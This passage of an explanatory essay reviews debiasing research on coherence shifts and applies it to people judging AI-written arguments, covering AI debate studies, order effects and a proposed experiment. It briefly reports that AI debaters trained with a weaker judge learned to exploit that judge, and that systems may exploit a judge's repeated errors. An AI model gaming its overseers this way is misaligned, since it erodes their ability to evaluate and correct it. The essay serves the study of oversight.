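Simon tested a late version of consider-the-opposite in his 2004 article on trials. According to Carbone, he asked participants near the end of the study, before their final decision, to consider that the other side might be right. This reduced coherence shifts by about half. Simon also noted that the shifts were not always large to begin with, which made a reduction hard to measure.

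This is the most encouraging result for coherence shifts themselves, and it suggests that people can partly undo a shift after it has begun. If a juror had moved 1.2 points toward her verdict, as the average student did in the first libel experiment, halving that shift would still leave 0.6 points. Carbone gave his instruction earlier and repeated it for every item, expecting a stronger effect, but found no benefit. However, he asked people to look for flaws in single items, not to make a case for the opposite verdict, so the comparison doesn't show that late instructions work better than early ones.

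Asking people for too many counterarguments can increase a bias instead of reducing it. In a 2002 study of hindsight bias by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people read about a war and how it ended, then listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias.

When people try to think of reasons, they pay attention to how hard it feels as well as to the reasons they find. A juror asked for two reasons to doubt a defendant's guilt may think of them easily and conclude that there is real doubt. If she has to find ten, she may struggle after the fourth, decide that the case for innocence must be weak, and become more confident that the defendant is guilty, even though she has thought of more reasons for doubt.

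This probably doesn't explain why Carbone's instruction failed. His students listed about 7.4 flaws on average across all the evidence, roughly one per item, which should not have felt difficult.

### Effort, awareness and accountability

Urging people to work harder has not reduced information distortion, and people who spend longer on a task do not distort less. However, the slower half of the students who played prosecutor and defense counsel showed no reliable bias, though nobody had assigned them to take longer. Careful people may distort just as much if they use the extra time to work out how each item fits their current view.

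Knowing that bias is a danger doesn't seem to help much either. At the end of the police experiment, about half of the officers guessed it was about objectivity or bias. What officers thought the study was about had no significant effect on their questions or their trust in the suspects. Some may have guessed only after finishing, so this is weaker evidence than warning a random half of them would have provided. But people's reports of their own bias have also repeatedly failed to match how much they distorted information, so they would have trouble knowing when to correct themselves.

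Accountability helped the salespeople but not the auditors in the experiment from 2000. Carbone told some mock jurors at the start that they would have to justify their verdict to lawyers in writing and to the researcher in person. He reminded them twice and suggested that they imagine persuading someone who saw the case differently. He predicted that this would make the shifts larger, because people want to appear decisive and consistent. The instructions had no detectable effect, even among those who said they felt pressure to justify themselves.

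His instruction was to give the reasons for a verdict, and people can do that sincerely after their view of the evidence has shifted. Having to explain how they weighed each item, including those against their verdict, would be a different test.

The newest studies are of little practical use. The one with MBA students did not test a way to reduce distortion or confidence. The 2025 consumer experiment doesn't show whether focusing on gains reduces distortion or focusing on losses increases it. Even if focusing on gains does reduce it, a juror can hardly ignore the harm that a wrong verdict would do.

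### Better judgments or lower confidence

A method can reduce confidence without making people more accurate. Suppose a juror is 96% sure of guilt in two cases. The evidence justifies 96% in the first but only 60% in the second, where she has misread several neutral items. After a warning about overconfidence, she lowers both estimates by ten percentage points. If she requires 95% for a conviction, she now acquits both defendants, including the one she had good reason to convict. She still can't tell the strong case from the weak one. Reading the neutral items correctly would lower only her estimate in the second case, to 60%.

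Most of these experiments used cases with no clearly correct verdict, so researchers can't tell whether a smaller shift reflects better judgment. When Simon's participants shifted half as much, they may have judged the arguments better or just moved all their ratings toward the middle.

In principle, the question used by Lord and his coauthors has the strongest case for improving accuracy. The juror described earlier ended up 60% sure of guilt instead of 50% because she first lowered her trust in a witness who contradicted her. If she asks herself how much weight she would have given him had he said "guilty", she returns to her original trust in him, because he would not have contradicted her. Bayes' rule then makes her 50% sure.

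Some evidence from real outcomes supports rating items separately. In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then an officer in the Israeli army, redesigned the interviews that helped assign recruits to jobs. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of how well each recruit would do. Kahneman had them score six traits instead, using factual questions about the recruit's past, and finish each score before starting the next. He later wrote that the new scores predicted commanders' ratings of the soldiers much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly.

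He had changed the questions as well as the order of judgment, so separate scoring can't account for all of the improvement. The interviewers disliked giving up their intuition, so he let them add an overall score at the end, after closing their eyes and imagining the recruit as a soldier. That score predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six trait scores.

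## People judging long arguments made by AI

Kahneman's interviewers could score recruits one trait at a time because there were only six traits. A long argument may contain dozens of claims that depend on one another, and AI systems can now write such arguments faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written largely by an AI model that is not public.

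A computer can check each step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated math papers have a Lean version. OpenAI says that some of the results without one could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it has revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's claim that its own audit found it.

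Even specialists can struggle to read such work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI's own confidence is also an unreliable guide. The company had earlier attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, and one of the proofs it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

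A reader who can't check a step has to judge whether it is plausible, and her opinion of the whole proof can influence that judgment. If a manuscript omits a calculation as routine, a reader who doubts the theorem may be more likely to suspect a gap than one who already believes it.

In a long argument, tiny shifts in a reader's confidence in each step can greatly change her confidence in the whole. Suppose a proof has 30 steps that must all be correct, and she thinks each one independently has a 98% chance of being right. The whole proof then has about a 55% chance of being right. If she starts to believe the result and raises each step to 99.5%, a change she would hardly notice, the chance for the whole proof rises to about 86%.

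### Two AI debaters or one adviser

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the judge could reach the right answer without checking everything herself. Developers could use her verdicts to train the systems by rewarding the winner. But if she makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, the systems may learn to exploit it.

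Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it. The assigned answer is right about half the time, so a judge who always trusts the AI will also be right about half the time.

Early experiments had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges answer reading-comprehension questions without full access to the text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar setup and found that debates between stronger AI systems helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate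 verdicts.

These findings are about how often judges' final answers were right. To learn whether judges who leaned toward one answer early tended to stay with it, researchers would have to track their estimates from round to round.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a critic's argument helps a weaker judge decide if a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. In another 2026 experiment, training debaters with a weaker AI judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

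### Judges who start with an opinion

Most early studies did not account for what judges already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. For each claim, they gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds reading and questioning either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. They completed 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

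Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

| Study | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
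| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The large gain in the third row is less impressive given the low starting point, because people who are right only 41% of the time on a question with two answers would improve just by guessing again. After the AI's arguments, the debate group was 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the percentages imply only about 90 and 80 people, so this gap could easily be due to chance. Two other groups also read a debate and answered individually before discussing it. They started at about 50% and improved by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was statistically reliable.

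In the COVID-19 study, debate also made people better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancy, in which they listened to a single adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

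Judges changed sides less often after debates than after consultancies. Judges with mainstream views changed sides in 24% of debates and 38% of consultancies, and skeptics did so in 28% and 35%. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

Most judges kept their first answer, and the confident ones were harder to correct. When judges started out wrong, debate changed their minds in 62% of sessions if their confidence was low, 50% if it was moderate and 33% if it was strong. Coherence shifts would produce this pattern, but so would Bayesian updating, because a person with a stronger prior needs more evidence to change sides. The 62% figure appears to come from only 13 sessions.

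The numbers Rahman and colleagues report imply that judges switched to a single consultant's side in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, although the paper describes people as often resisting. When the judge had been right and the consultant was wrong, judges switched about half the time. If one fluent AI can reverse an existing opinion this often, it can probably give a leaning to someone who doesn't have one yet.

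### Asking before the AI answers

In practice, judges will often know which answer an AI system favors before they check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three out of four questions.

In the first study, 192 people gave a probability for each answer, questioned the AI and then gave their probabilities again. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. People who had not read these arguments multiplied their odds on the AI's preferred answer by about 5 on average, compared with about 3 for those who had. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end at 83% without the arguments, or 74% with them.

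Seeing both sides made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but did not reliably improve their accuracy overall. Their final probabilities were also somewhat less accurate, because people who had not seen both sides trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right. Whether seeing both sides is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors would do.

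The second study comes closer to tracking how a person's leaning changes over time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, giving a probability three times per question: before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. On average, their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Giving them a list of AI-generated questions to investigate did not help.

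Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that did not settle the question. That may be right, but the participants chose what to look up, so selective search could also explain the result. Some questions may also have been misleading, so that even an unbiased person would have found more support online for the wrong answer.

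A comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer could help test the second possibility. Their overall accuracy was 73%, about the same as in the main groups (73% and 74%). If they also became more confident in the same wrong answers the AI had given, the questions would be at least part of the cause.

### The first speaker's advantage

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same facts, and each spoke three times.

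In most of the debates, the researchers gave one side a slanted style, in which it leaned heavily on facts from its opening speech, used a logical fallacy, added professional jargon or used more words than it needed. Overall, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the slanted side. The researchers had kept only slanted debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates in these styles might have less effect.

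The estimated effect of the wordier style was 11 points, the largest of the four, but it was not statistically reliable on its own. The wordier speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Speaking order seemed to matter more. In debates without a slanted style, 71% of people chose the first speaker's suspect. People were right 75% of the time when the speaker accusing the real culprit went first, but 32% when that speaker went second.

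However, each story always had the same speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues say that this balance removes confounding, but with only four stories, the first speakers could have had the more convincing case in most of them. The six AI judges chose the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the same debates, which hints against this explanation, but they may weigh evidence differently from people.

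AI judges can also show order effects. Their apparent preference for the second speaker in the detective debates could easily be chance, but Carro and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that judges can favor the second speaker when one debater answers the other within a round. They therefore had both debaters write at the same time and presented the arguments in both orders. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an experiment with only AI judges, warns that they may not judge as people do, particularly on subjective questions where prior beliefs matter. An order effect in AI judges is therefore weak evidence about people, who may even show the opposite effect.

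Human judges were also poor at noticing the slant. Only 30% of those who read a slanted debate correctly identified the slanted side. These judges sided with it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing a slant may lead people to discount the argument. But participants answered these questions after giving their verdicts, so rejecting a side may instead have led them to see its style as biased.

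Confidence did not predict accuracy in this study. People who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. In the study of scientific topics, by contrast, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. This may be because the detective stories were more misleading. For each story, the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious.

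Combining several people's verdicts may help. Carro and colleagues found their highest accuracy among human judges, up to 65%, when they combined independent votes and gave confident judges more weight. Group discussion after the debate did not reliably improve accuracy. But combining votes can cancel out errors only if they go in different directions. If everyone on a panel reads the same side first, they may all lean the same way, so it would be sensible to reverse the order for half of them.

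### Would these judges reinterpret the evidence?

No study seems to have measured coherence shifts in people who judge AI debates. The experiments above recorded verdicts and confidence, but not how people rated the individual claims before and after they started to favor one side. A judge can keep her first answer because she reinterprets what the other side says, or because she understands it correctly and finds it too weak. Researchers can't tell which happened from verdicts alone, so it is still a conjecture that coherence shifts affect how people judge AI debates.

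Coherence shifts could plausibly affect people who judge AI debates. Like the libel case, the debates give people many arguments for two sides. In the detective debates, both sides interpreted the same ambiguous facts. An articulate first speaker could give most judges an early favorite, much as a strong first item did in the experiments with gambles.

The best reason for doubt is that a judge in a debate hears from an opponent, who has an incentive to point out the other interpretation. People deciding alone have to think of it themselves. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading an argument for each answer made people less willing to follow the AI.

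Hearing both sides is not enough to prevent coherence shifts, though. The students in the libel case read both parties' arguments and still shifted. But they did not get a reply aimed at a particular misreading, such as "My opponent treats this as proof of guilt, but it fits my account equally well." Such a reply might work like an instruction to consider the opposite, although the judge may already distrust the person making it.

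Claims that a judge can check also leave less room for reinterpretation. If software confirms that a quotation is accurate, she can't dismiss it as invented because it weakens the side she favors. A Lean proof goes further, since the computer checks every step. People still have to judge what the quotation shows and whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript.

People's explanations of their verdicts in the detective study fit this idea. Those who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people chose what to cite after deciding, and the physical evidence may have been more helpful in some stories than in others. To find out whether focusing on physical evidence makes judges more accurate, an experiment would have to direct randomly chosen judges toward it.

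### An experiment that could settle it

The rating methods from the legal and consumer experiments would work here with a few changes. Researchers would need several dozen questions with known answers, because four stories are too few to separate the effect of speaking order from the details of each case. For each question, they could proceed as follows:

1. Judges rate about a dozen claims in isolation, mixed with unrelated ones, before they know what the debate is about. Some claims favor each side, and others are neutral according to people who know the question but have no leaning.
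2. The judges read one speech from each side. Chance decides which comes first.
3. They rate the claims again, and only then say which answer they favor and how likely it is to be right.
4. They read the rebuttals, give a final probability and rate the claims a third time.

The two opening speeches should be written independently, so that their wording stays the same in either order. By the second ratings, every judge will have read the same words, and only the order will differ. If researchers collected these ratings after just one speech, a difference between the groups might only show that they had read different arguments.

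The neutral claims matter most. In a case about a stolen necklace, one might be that the housekeeper left work early on the day of the theft. If a debater interprets this fact, judges could have good reason to change their rating. The neutral claims should therefore appear in a background summary that both sides accept, and neither debater should discuss them.

Suppose people who read the case against the housekeeper first come to see her early departure as suspicious, while those who read it second do not. Because the order was random, this would be good evidence that reading that case first made people lean against her, and that this leaning changed how they read the evidence. The shift could also go the other way, toward the side people read last.

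If order affected the verdicts but not the ratings of neutral claims, a simpler explanation than a coherence shift would be more likely, such as people remembering one speech better than the other. If order affected neither, the opponent's presence might have prevented the shift, or the order might never have given either side a lead. Adding a group who read only one side's speeches could help to separate these possibilities, because their ratings of the neutral claims should shift if the opponent's presence had prevented the shift in the other groups.

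Another group should rate the claims three times without reading any debate, to show how much ratings change through repetition alone. Some judges should also skip the midway questions, in case answering them affects the verdict. Because the debated questions have known answers, researchers could check whether the people whose ratings shift most are also most often confident and wrong.

The experiment would need about 400 judges for each of the two speaking orders, if every judge saw one debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the orders. That is more than twice as many people as the detective study had in total, but these debates take only minutes to read, and the same AI system could write all of them.
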